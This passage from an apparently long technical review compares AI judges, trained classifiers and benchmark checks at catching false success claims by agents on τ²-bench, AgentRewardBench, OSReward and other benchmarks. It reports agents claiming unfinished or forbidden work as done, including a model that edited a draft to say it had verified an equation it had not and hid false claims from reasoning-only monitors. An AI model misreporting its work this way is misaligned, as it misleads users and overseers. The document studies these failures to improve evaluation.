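Advani also trained much simpler programs to detect false successes. They count the words and word pairs in a text, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On τ²-bench, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data, using only the closing message. On AppWorld, they reached 0.95 using the sequence of calls to the apps. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

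A program that reads only the last message can beat a large model that reads everything because it was trained on thousands of labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no examples. It cannot tell whether the refund exists, since its only input is the claim. The phrases that mattered most include "has been", "successfully", "refund of", "I cannot" and "to a human". Many airline tasks are designed so that the right response is to refuse, and on those tasks a statement that something "has been processed" is itself a sign of failure.

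Another reason is that Advani used much the same phrases to select the false successes. Every false success contains a claim of completion and no admission of failure. The true successes were not filtered this way, so they can include runs that rightly ended in a refusal. The classifier is therefore partly detecting the labelling rule.

Advani checked for this. Removing the 30 most important phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message lowered it by about 0.01. However, the first check split the runs at random, and the second appears to have done so too, judging by its scores. A random split can put the same task in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can do well by recognising the tasks that agents usually fail. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and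 0.70, not far above Sonnet's 0.640. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, however, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83.

The 0.95 on AppWorld reflects even less of a check of the state. Like the judges there, the classifier compared two kinds of failed run, so it learned to predict whether a failing agent would report success and never had to recognise a completed task. It associated long series of read requests with false claims, and repeated attempts to place an order with honest ones.

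Advani's most striking practical claim is that if a company sends 10% of runs to human reviewers, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. These two numbers are not comparable. The share of false successes in a test set follows from the published figures:

share = flag rate × precision / recall

The implied share of false successes is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. So the classifier seems to have been tested on a realistic mix of runs and the judge on the balanced set. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. The judge's 13% is still poor, but comparing it with the classifier's 72% makes it look much worse than it is. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the fairer comparison is 0.83 for the classifier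 against 0.64 for the judge.

Im tried a check that takes just as little effort but does look at what the agent did. It compares whether the task called for any change to the database with whether the agent made one. Someone has to specify for each task whether a change was called for, and the log of tool calls shows whether the agent made one. In 120 runs that two people labelled by hand, the check caught all 11 cases in which an agent made a forbidden change. It can't detect a refund of the wrong amount, and it missed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

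### Newer judges

Advani's judges are no longer current, and the study reports how well they ranked runs, not how many failures they passed. Im's experiment helps on both counts. A GPT-4.1-mini judge, reading the transcripts of 2,160 airline and retail runs, passed 929 of the 1,007 that failed the state check, or 92%. Im then gave the 120 hand-labelled runs, without any length limit, to stronger judges as well:

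| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol + policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Im's two-fact rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 82% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, was clearly better than the older models. By Im's estimates, of all the runs, people would fail about 43% and Sol wrongly passed 13%, so it passed roughly 30% of the runs that should have failed. That is a big improvement on 92%, and suggests Advani's ceiling of 0.65 would not hold for a judge like this. But Sol still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes.

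A judge needs the airline's policy to recognise a forbidden change. With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also wrongly marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures. The policy mostly made Sol stricter, and it had almost no effect on the two weaker models.

People also found this hard. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, initially agreed on whether a run had followed the policy only 65% of the time, and 74% of the time after meeting to align their criteria.

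### Overlooked, or never shown?

Any judge that read a full τ²-bench transcript could have noticed when an agent claimed to have made a refund but no refund call had succeeded. The judges still did little better than guessing, so much of the false credit in Advani's study came from judges giving too little weight to evidence in the transcript.

It is hard to tell how much missing evidence contributed to the judges' errors. For forbidden actions, a judge without the policy or the specification lacked the deciding fact. Tool results may also have been incomplete, since Advani cut them to 300 characters for the classifiers and does not specify whether the judges saw the same shortened text. Im's results suggest that such cuts matter little, since lifting the limits on GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts changed its verdict on only one of the 11 forbidden changes. On AppWorld, however, the judges lacked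 evidence because they saw the names of the calls without their contents or results.

### False claims in ordinary use

Outside benchmarks there is usually no target database to compare with, so developers have to estimate false claims in other ways. In a simulation reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn for each, and labelled the results automatically. Sol misrepresented its completion of work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in a similar simulation.

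This is encouraging, but the automated labels are themselves an AI judge's verdicts, so the count leaves out any false claims the labelling model missed. The 30% is still meaningful if the labelling model misses the same share of false claims from the two models being compared, but OpenAI does not show that it does.

Agents still claim work they have not done. During internal use, OpenAI's monitor caught Sol editing a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. The script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it.

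OpenAI also tested monitors that read only a model's reasoning. On coding tasks with broken tools or impossible requirements, these monitors missed some of Sol's false claims because the reasoning looked harmless. Sol often treated the broken tool as a temporary problem, or planned to be open about it, and then presented unverified work as finished in its closing message. Four of Advani's five judges scored higher when they weren't shown the closing message, but in these Sol runs the false claim appeared there.

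## Judging web agents from the last page they reached

The judges in Advani's study read only text. A web agent works through pages designed for people, so its judge can also be shown the page the agent ended on. One page takes little space to store, and it often shows the result of the work, such as an order confirmation or a saved form. AgentRewardBench, the 2025 benchmark by Lù and colleagues, measured how much that page helps the judge.

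The benchmark contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on tasks from five earlier benchmarks. WebArena has self-hosted copies of shopping, forum, code-hosting and map sites, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on pictures. WorkArena and its harder extension, WorkArena++, use the office software ServiceNow. AssistantBench has questions that agents answer using the open web. An expert reviewed every run and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether it had repeated itself needlessly. The expert could consult the environment when the screenshots were not enough to decide, but the twelve AI judges that Lù and colleagues compared with the experts could not.

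### A picture or an outline

Two common ways to show a judge a web page are a screenshot and an accessibility tree. A screenshot is a picture of what the browser window displayed. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page that browsers produce mainly for screen readers. It lists the page's headings, links, buttons and form fields, with their labels and current values. On a checkout page it might contain a heading "Your order", a ticked box for gift wrapping and a button labelled "Place order".

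Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a tree of the page's structure can reveal meaning that the pixels obscure, while a screenshot keeps visual relationships that the tree lacks. The tree can include a table row far below the edge of the window, but a judge usually can't tell from it which of two product photos shows a red sofa.

### What the final page added

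Lù and colleagues tested four versions of a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. They gave one version the final screenshot, one the final accessibility tree, one both, and one neither.

The judge that saw neither the screenshot nor the tree still received the task and, for every step, the page's address and the agent's action and reasoning. Its precision, the share of runs it passed that had actually succeeded, was 60.7%. Adding only the tree raised this to 61.5%, and adding only the screenshot raised it to 64.5%. Adding both was no better than adding the screenshot alone.

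The screenshot brought a small gain, but with it the judge recognised 78.3% of the real successes, against 86.1% with the tree. The judge therefore passed fewer successful runs and fewer failed ones with the screenshot.

A judge that passes runs at random has a precision equal to the success rate. That rate was 32% in a subset of 292 of these runs that *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used for a later test. If the rate is similar in the full set, the list of steps and the agent's reasoning raised the judge's precision from about 32% to 61%, and the final page added at most another four points. Those four points are uncertain because, on the same assumption, each precision figure is based on roughly 500 passed runs and has a standard error of about two points.

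It would be a mistake to conclude that final pages contain little useful evidence. There are at least three ways to get such a small gap:

- The deciding fact is somewhere else. When the task is a question, the answer is in the agent's message, and the pages that support it may be ones the agent visited earlier.
- The steps already contain the fact. If an agent fills in a form and never clicks "Save", the click is absent from the list of actions too.
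- The page shows the fact, and the judge gives it too little weight.

The ablation can't separate these, but a comparison between models helps. GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o both judged the runs from the steps and the final tree. For every 100 runs that had really succeeded, GPT-4o mini wrongly passed about 54 failures and GPT-4o about 36, while GPT-4o recognised only three fewer successes. GPT-4o wrongly passed about a third fewer failures with the same evidence, so GPT-4o mini had overlooked or underweighted something it was shown.

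Stronger judges also seem to make more use of screenshots. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model to review 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. With screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 14 runs as successes that the benchmark had wrongly failed, and Claude identified 10. Without screenshots, those counts fell to 8 and 6. But the test removed screenshots from every step, not just the last one, and included desktop tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the final page.

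### Judges against the benchmarks' own checks

None of the twelve judges reached a precision of 70%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks, which compare the agent's answer or the state of the site with a stored solution, reached 83.8%. But they passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

Precision and recall together determine how many failures an evaluator passes for every 100 real successes:

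wrongly passed = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × 100

For the rule-based checks this gives 55.9 × 0.162 / 0.838, or about 11.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Successes passed, per 100 real successes | Failures passed, per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 83 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 76 | 34 |
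| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 78 | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini, tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 86 | 54 |

For every 100 successes the experts counted, the rules would count about 67 and GPT-4o about 119. The rules thus understate how well agents do, while the judges overstate it. Which errors matter more depends on how the results are used. For someone collecting successful runs as training examples, the 36 failures GPT-4o would accept along with 83 real successes matter more than the successes it would reject.

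Lù and colleagues found that judges sometimes believed the agent's reasoning although the page contradicted it, and sometimes overlooked one requirement of a longer instruction. An agent's notes can also be misleading. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 agents a running memory of their progress. In some failed runs, the memory recorded a nearly finished task although the agent had missed a click or never saved a form. The reviewers used the memory only to find out what the agent had been trying to do, and did not let it override the state of the site or the screenshots.

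### Why fixed checks reject good work

A rule-based check can only accept what its author anticipated. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that follows WebArena's evaluation method, describes the main kinds of check. An "exact match" check requires the answer to be identical to the stored one, and a "must include" check passes any answer that contains the stored text. A third kind uses a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the stored one. For tasks that change something on a site, other checks compare the final URL with the expected one, or read particular elements of the page after the agent has finished.

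In one WebArena run that Dong and colleagues examined, the agent had to find book recommendations on a forum. It correctly listed the five posts among the top ten that recommended a single book, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure because its program compared strings and the answer did not match the expected text. Nothing on the final page could have changed that score, though a person, or a judge able to read the posts, could see that the list was right.

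An AssistantBench run shows a different kind of wrong verdict. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, from Google. The benchmark recorded a failure. The agent had no answer, so a judge looking at the last page would rightly call the task unfinished. But the run shows little about the agent's ability, because the environment blocked the task.

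The last page is more useful in a third case, from WorkArena. The agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The benchmark correctly marked this run as a failure. A judge could have reached the same verdict from either the final screenshot or the list of actions alone.

Text matching can also pass answers that should fail. An agent that lists several candidates, one of them correct, can pass a "must include" check without having answered the question. This is one reason the rules' precision is 83.8% and not 100%. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that WebArena has 176 tasks with "must include" checks and 45 with "exact match" checks. The developers of the Surfer 2 agent replaced both with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, partly to tolerate harmless differences in wording and partly to stop passing answers just because they contain the right text. The vote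 is less predictable than a fixed rule, and the agent's score now depends on how well GPT-4.1 judges.

### How many successes do the checks miss?

Later audits suggest that the checks may miss fewer successes than a recall of 55.9% implies. If 32% of runs succeed, that recall means that about 18% of recorded failures should have been recorded as successes. Dong and colleagues found 8 such errors, or 9%, among 93 recorded failures from AgentRewardBench. WebArena's checks had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs and VisualWebArena's 3 of 23. There were no such errors among the 24 runs from WorkArena, whose checks read the fields of database records, or the 23 from AssistantBench, although 5 of those tasks were broken.

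The sample is small. It contains no WorkArena++ runs and weights the other four benchmarks about equally, so the two figures need not conflict. Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as success. Two groups of people gave the same verdict on 86% of 104 runs, which were chosen from the 150 to include every run on which the two AI reviewers had disagreed. The experts' labels in AgentRewardBench are the best available standard for these runs, but some apparent errors by judges and rules are probably errors in the labels.

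Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 agents in four configurations on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and reviewed every run that the official evaluator had failed. They changed a verdict only when the evidence clearly showed that the agent had met the task's requirements.

| Step limit | Written guidance for the agent | Passed by the evaluator | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
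| 15 | No | 49 | 58 |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 |

So the evaluator passed between 75% and 84% of the successful runs. The true recall could be somewhat lower, because Gan and colleagues did not review the runs that had passed, so any wrongly passed runs still count as successes in both columns. Strict formatting requirements caused some of the wrong failures. In others, the agent changed the site as requested but the final rule did not detect the change, or the agent reached a valid result but ended the run with a kind of action the evaluator did not accept.

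These errors can also distort comparisons between agents. Without the written guidance, the official scores fell from 49 to 43 when the agents were allowed more steps. After review, the scores fell only from 58 to 57. Most of the official drop came from the evaluator's errors, but someone relying on the official scores might have looked for a reason why extra steps harm an agent.

### Newer judges on the same runs

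The judges in the original comparison are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones wrongly pass far fewer failed runs. Subramanian showed four current judges the steps and the final accessibility tree, without screenshots, for 292 AgentRewardBench runs. Precision was 81% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 89% for Claude Opus 5.5. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.6 wrongly passed 14 of the 200 failed runs and Opus 6.

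Part of this improvement comes from the newer models being stricter. GPT-5.6 recognised 65% of the successes and Opus 54%, well below GPT-4o's 83% on the larger set, and Opus now rejects about as many good runs as the fixed rules did. But the newer models also rank runs well, with an AUROC of 0.933 for Opus. Lowering the threshold for passing would recover some of the rejected successes but also pass more failed runs. A model trained specifically for judging can also balance precision and recall more evenly. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 74% and a recall of 79% on AgentRewardBench for a judge with 9 billion parameters. On phone tasks, a simple GPT-5-mini judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) judged 90.8% of 931 runs correctly.

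The experts' other two questions, on needless repetition and unintended side effects, show more clearly what a judge can miss when it sees only the steps and the last page. Subramanian's four judges recognised repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, since the repeated actions are in the list of steps. Their F1 scores for side effects were only 27% to 34%. These figures are rough because only 19 of the runs had side effects, but the difference is large. An agent that changes the wrong record and then moves on may leave no sign of it on the final page. The wrong click is still in the list of steps, but the judge may need to see the earlier page to recognise it as wrong.

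## Screenshots against the agent's own account in computer-use runs

A computer-use agent uses a mouse and keyboard to operate whatever is on the screen, such as a website, phone app or desktop program. Its runs can be very long, so the final screens show only a small part of the work, and a judge may come to depend on what the agent wrote along the way. Sun and colleagues tested this with OSReward, a benchmark that gives every judge both screenshots and text. They altered one or the other and looked at how the verdicts changed.

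### The runs and the judges' view

OSReward contains 1,019 runs on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, some of them 100 steps long. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks and failed 57% of them. Three annotators independently labelled each run after going through every screenshot, thought and action. They all agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers together settled or discarded the rest. When a task asked a question, the annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not find or check it on the computer.

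The 27 judges saw less than the annotators did. Each got the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking where the agent had clicked, and the text of every thought and action in the run. In a 100-step run, a judge saw five of the screens and all of the agent's text. The prompt included a warning that the action history might contain false claims of success and that a listed action might not have worked.

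### Accuracy on the full set and the hard subset

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the runs. On OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 difficult runs, it was right on 69.7%, and the average judge was right on 52%.

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Hard subset: accuracy | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | 69.7% | 30% | 30% |
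| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12% | 8% | 67.3% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | 63.0% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31% | 3% | 39.4% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 54% | under 1% | 31.1% | 98% | 1% |
| *Always "fail"* | *56.8%* | *0%* | *100%* | *69.7%* | *0%* | *100%* |

A judge that answered "fail" every time would match Opus on the hard subset, because about 70% of those runs are failures. The published percentages imply 198 failures and 86 successes. The always-fail judge gets all 198 failures right and no successes:

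198 / 284 = 69.7%

Opus gets 138 of the failures and 60 of the successes right, which also adds up to 198. The two judges are equally accurate, but the always-fail judge is less useful because it can't tell a success from a failure. Balanced accuracy, the average of success recall and fail recall, reflects this difference. It is 69.7% for Opus and 50% for the always-fail judge.

The 70% doesn't estimate how judges do in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues drew the subset mostly from runs on which their annotators had disagreed and deliberately raised the share of failures. The labels were also hard to get right. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the subset, they found 18 that people had labelled wrong.

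### Which way the judges err

Most judges are too lenient. Across all of them, wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one. Accepting an incomplete task, where the agent stopped short of the goal, made up two thirds of all errors. (A strong vision-language model sorted the errors into types, and people checked its work.)

The set has 579 failures and 440 successes, which explains only part of the excess of wrongful acceptances, because that imbalance alone would give a ratio of about 1.3 to one, not three to one. Going by their recall figures, the 27 judges passed 23% of failures and rejected 7% of successes on average, which if anything implies a ratio above three to one.

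Most but not all of the judges are lenient. GPT-5.2's recall figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. Sun and colleagues therefore can't be right that accepting incomplete tasks is every judge's leading error and makes up at least 48% of its mistakes. The strongest judges have similar error rates in both directions. Opus accepted 11% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes, so it made more wrongful acceptances than wrongful rejections mostly because the set contains more failures.

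### A command that never appeared

In one of the false successes, the agent had to run `git status`, which lists what has changed in a software project since its last saved version. Neither the command nor its output appears in the terminal, yet the agent's narration reads as if it had finished the task. The annotators marked the run as a failure, but several judges passed it.

If the agent had run the command, the terminal would normally have shown it with its output, and the list of actions would presumably have included it. A success would therefore have looked different to the judge, so the judge seems to have underweighted the evidence rather than lacked it. Sun and colleagues likewise describe this as a case in which the agent's narration overrode the evidence in the terminal.

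In another of their examples, a spreadsheet task, the agent enters a plausible formula and saves the file, but the formula returns zero even though the source data on the screen are not zero. A judge could get this wrong even without reading the agent's reasoning, because entering a formula and saving the file looks like success.

### Changing the text and changing the screenshots

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues reran judges on the same runs with one part of the input altered.

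| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thought and action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Remove the red click marker | No loss | 5–7% |
| *Change nothing and rerun with random sampling* | *Stable* | *6–9%* |

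A judge that samples its words at random changes 6% to 9% of its verdicts from one run to the next (last row), so the flips after the screenshot changes are no more than one would expect from chance. The flip rate after removing all text is far above that range, and the rate after removing only the thoughts is a little above it.

A flip can correct an error as well as cause one, and the two columns together show how often each happened. With two possible verdicts, every flip goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so

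spoiled + corrected = share flipped
spoiled − corrected = loss of accuracy

Removing all text turned 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the agent's thoughts spoiled 6.7% and corrected 4.9%. It therefore fixed almost as many verdicts as it spoiled, although some of the changes in each direction are probably noise.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the text drives the verdict and that "the visual cues that look essential barely matter". The first claim is better supported than the second. They removed the text completely, but the screenshot tests they describe always left the judge at least one image, so those tests don't show that a judge could do without any. In a further test, they varied the number of closing screenshots from one to sixteen, and accuracy changed by two or three points without a trend. One closing screenshot therefore did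 about as well as sixteen on this benchmark, though other studies found that more screenshots helped.

The loss was 7.2 points when all the text was removed and 1.8 when only the thoughts were removed, so most of it seems to come from the actions. An action such as a click or a typed search term records what the agent did, not how well it went. Some actions also contain the result. When the task is a question, the agent gives its answer in its last action, and a judge can hardly mark an answer it can't see. This may partly explain why the loss was several times larger on the web. Sun and colleagues point to typed text in general, which the last few screenshots often don't show.

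### Does the agent's account explain the leniency?

Sun and colleagues infer from these tests that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's narrative, so a confident closing claim can fool them. This is plausible, since Advani's experiment with rewritten closing messages showed that wording alone can change a verdict. On the hard subset, judges were also worse at catching failures where the agent misread the screen than planning failures, which a reader can spot in the agent's text.

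But the input tests don't establish that the thoughts make judges lenient. If the thoughts have that effect, removing them should make judges fail more of the failed runs. Sun and colleagues report how much accuracy fell and how many verdicts flipped, but not how many of the flips went from pass to fail. The same totals could come from a judge that became stricter, more lenient, or just less reliable.

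Accuracy falls without the thoughts, so they must also contain true information. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar loss for judges of web agents, whose recognition of real successes fell by up to 13 points without the agents' original reasoning. In the same study, changing only the reasoning text raised the judges' false positive rates.

A better test of the inference is whether judges are still lenient when they never see the account. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges the full sequence of screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on VisualWebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld, but left out the agents' reasoning. The judges were still lenient. In one run, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for it, put the first result in the cart without comparing prices and never checked out. The judge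 passed the run and wrote a justification.

Three of their judges also appear in OSReward. The table gives the share of failed runs that each one passed:

| Judge | OSReward, with the agent's reasoning | OSWorld, without it | VisualWebArena, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 14% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29% | 28% | 42% |

The last two columns are not clearly lower than the first, as they should be if the agent's reasoning were the main cause of leniency. The comparison is loose, because the tasks, agents and judges' settings all differ. The labels for OSWorld and VisualWebArena come from programs, which sometimes fail good runs and so make a judge look more lenient than it is. An agent's last action on OSWorld can also include a sentence on why the task is complete, so the judges may have seen some closing claims. Even with these caveats,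 the judges were still lenient without the agent's reasoning.

### When the images stay the same and the text changes

A controlled experiment from another field suggests that the answer depends on the judge. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, studied agents that make short videos. Each request asks for two events in order, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it, and the judge must decide whether the second event happened. In 59 of the 109 clips it did not. Xu kept the video frames the same and varied the accompanying text. These are the shares of the incomplete clips that each judge accepted:

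| Judge | Frames only | With narration describing the second event | With a log recording a success | With the same log and an instruction to use only the frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 37% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 47% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

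A false log reversed most of the correct rejections by the three Qwen models, whose weights are public. The closed models' verdicts hardly changed, although Xu's budget allowed only 34 incomplete clips for GPT-5.5 and 10 for Claude Opus 5. The models differed in how much they relied on the log, not in how well they judged the images: without any text, Qwen3-VL-8B judged the clips nearly as well as GPT-5.4-mini did.

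The log differs somewhat from an agent's account because it included a supposed confirmation of the event by an automatic check. The narration is closer to such an account, and it had a smaller effect. The text also mattered mostly when the images were ambiguous. On real videos that plainly showed a different action, a false log of success raised acceptance by at most 20 percentage points, and by at most 6 for the two Qwen3 models.

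The same models rank similarly on OSReward, where Qwen3-VL-8B passed 40% of the failed runs, GPT-5.4-mini 13% and GPT-5.5 12%. Reliance on the agent's text could well explain much of the weaker open judges' leniency. It is a less convincing explanation for the closed judges, which passed fewer failed runs and barely changed their verdicts when given false text in Xu's test.

Besides reliance on the agent's account, missing evidence probably explains some of the judges' leniency. Sun and colleagues also ran eight judges on OSWorld and found that the share of failed runs they passed rose from 20% on shorter runs to 37% on runs of more than 16 steps. They attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that a long task is complete. That explanation does not fit well with their finding that up to sixteen screenshots brought no steady gain. Sixteen may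 still be too few for a run of 50 or 100 steps, or long tasks may be harder to judge.

### The thoughts of software agents

The effect of an agent's thoughts can also be measured with software agents. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict, without running the code, whether an agent's fix for a reported bug was correct. They trained separate versions on different parts of the record so that each could learn to use the parts it was given. Each version picked the most promising of 26 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs.

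| What the model read | Accuracy of its verdicts | Problems for which it picked a correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| The fix and the full run | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The run, apparently without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Only the fix | 68.0% | 37.6% |

At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of the problems, so even the best version missed many good fixes. Leaving out the thoughts lowered accuracy by three points and the score for choosing fixes by 1.4 points, which is only 7 problems out of 500. As with OSReward, the thoughts helped a little on average.

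Jain and colleagues nevertheless warn that the agent's thoughts can mislead the model. In one run that the model wrongly accepted, they measured its attention, an internal measure of how strongly it draws on each part of the text. The two passages that received the most attention were ones where the agent congratulated itself, with phrases such as "Great! The fix works." This suggests that such passages can sway the model, but it is a single case, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage decided the verdict. A more direct test would delete those sentences and see whether the model still accepted the fix.

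### Fewer failures passed on the same evidence

If judges give too little weight to what they see, it should be possible to improve them without showing them more about the run. Using more compute with the same judges helped only a little. Sun and colleagues found that extra reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model they tried and 0.4 points for the strongest. A majority vote of the top three judges scored about one point higher than the best single judge.

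For 99% of the runs, at least one judge gave the right verdict. This does not by itself show that the evidence was nearly always sufficient, because if one judge passes almost everything and another is quick to reject, one of them will usually be right whatever the evidence.

Training made a larger difference. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 97,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then trained it further, mainly on false successes. With the same kind of view and the same prompt as before, the share of failed runs it judged successful on OSReward fell from 40% to 14%. The share of successful runs it rejected rose from 1% to 13%, so part of the change came from the model becoming stricter. But its balanced accuracy also rose from 79% to 86%, which stricter judging alone would be unlikely to produce.

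Andrade and colleagues got a similar result without any training by splitting the judge's work into two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down how people usually do such a task. It then reads the run alongside these notes and gives a verdict. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the share of failed runs it passed from 60% to 35%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 4% to 8%. For GPT-5, the share of failed runs passed fell from 22% to 13%, and the share of successful runs rejected hardly changed. In the cheapest-product case, the judge now detected that the agent had never compared prices, which was already evident from the screenshots and actions.

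## Choosing which screenshots the judge reads

A long run can leave a hundred screenshots or more, and the one that decides the verdict may come from any point in it. The judge may never see that screenshot if it reads only the last few, or may overlook it if it reads them all. Developers of judges for web agents tried both approaches before they began having a model search the run for the screenshots that matter.

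### Three judges of web agents

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a judge that reads the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but no list of actions. Researchers still use it for agents on live websites. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), for example, GPT-4o judges each run from its last 15 screenshots and the final response.

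*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found two weaknesses in this method. The final answers often contained false claims, which the judge accepted, and long runs had more screenshots than it could handle well. The paper's own judge, WebJudge, never reads the final answer. It first lists the key requirements of the task, then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and finally decides whether the run succeeded from the list of actions and the screenshots rated at or above a threshold. On runs by six agents on 300 web tasks, WebJudge agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time using GPT-4o and 86% using o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. WebVoyager's judge, which could mark only five of the agents, agreed with them 74% and 79% of the time.

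Leaving out the final answer protects the judge from false claims, but it also hides some failures. In one run, an agent had to list the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps on the website of New York's transport authority. It reached the right page and extracted the names, but never gave them to the user. A judge that doesn't read the answer could easily pass this run.

The example comes from Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, who work at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, does read the final answer, but checks it against the screenshots. This is how they set up the three judges for comparison:

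| | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | All, or the last 30 of a longer run | The most relevant to the task | The most relevant to each criterion |
| Action history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scored list of criteria (rubric) | No | No | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |

### Screenshots for each criterion

In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the best men's face wash according to the magazines GQ or Men's Health, then buy it on Amazon.

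The verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone, before the model has seen the run. Here it has three criteria: identify the face wash that either magazine ranks best, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may without the user's permission. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Other early rubrics included demands the user had never made, such as a web link for every song the agent found.

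Next, the verifier scores the run from its text only. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion, on a scale up to 10. The face-wash run has 14 screenshots, numbered from 0 to 13. These are the ratings of four of them:

| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Find it on Amazon | Progress the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

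For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few screenshots with the highest ratings. When two have the same rating, it ranks the later one higher because that one is more likely to show the current state. The verifier therefore keeps screenshot 9 as evidence for the first criterion, although it is irrelevant to the other two. A judge that read only the last three screenshots would see the purchase but not the page that best shows which product the magazine recommended.

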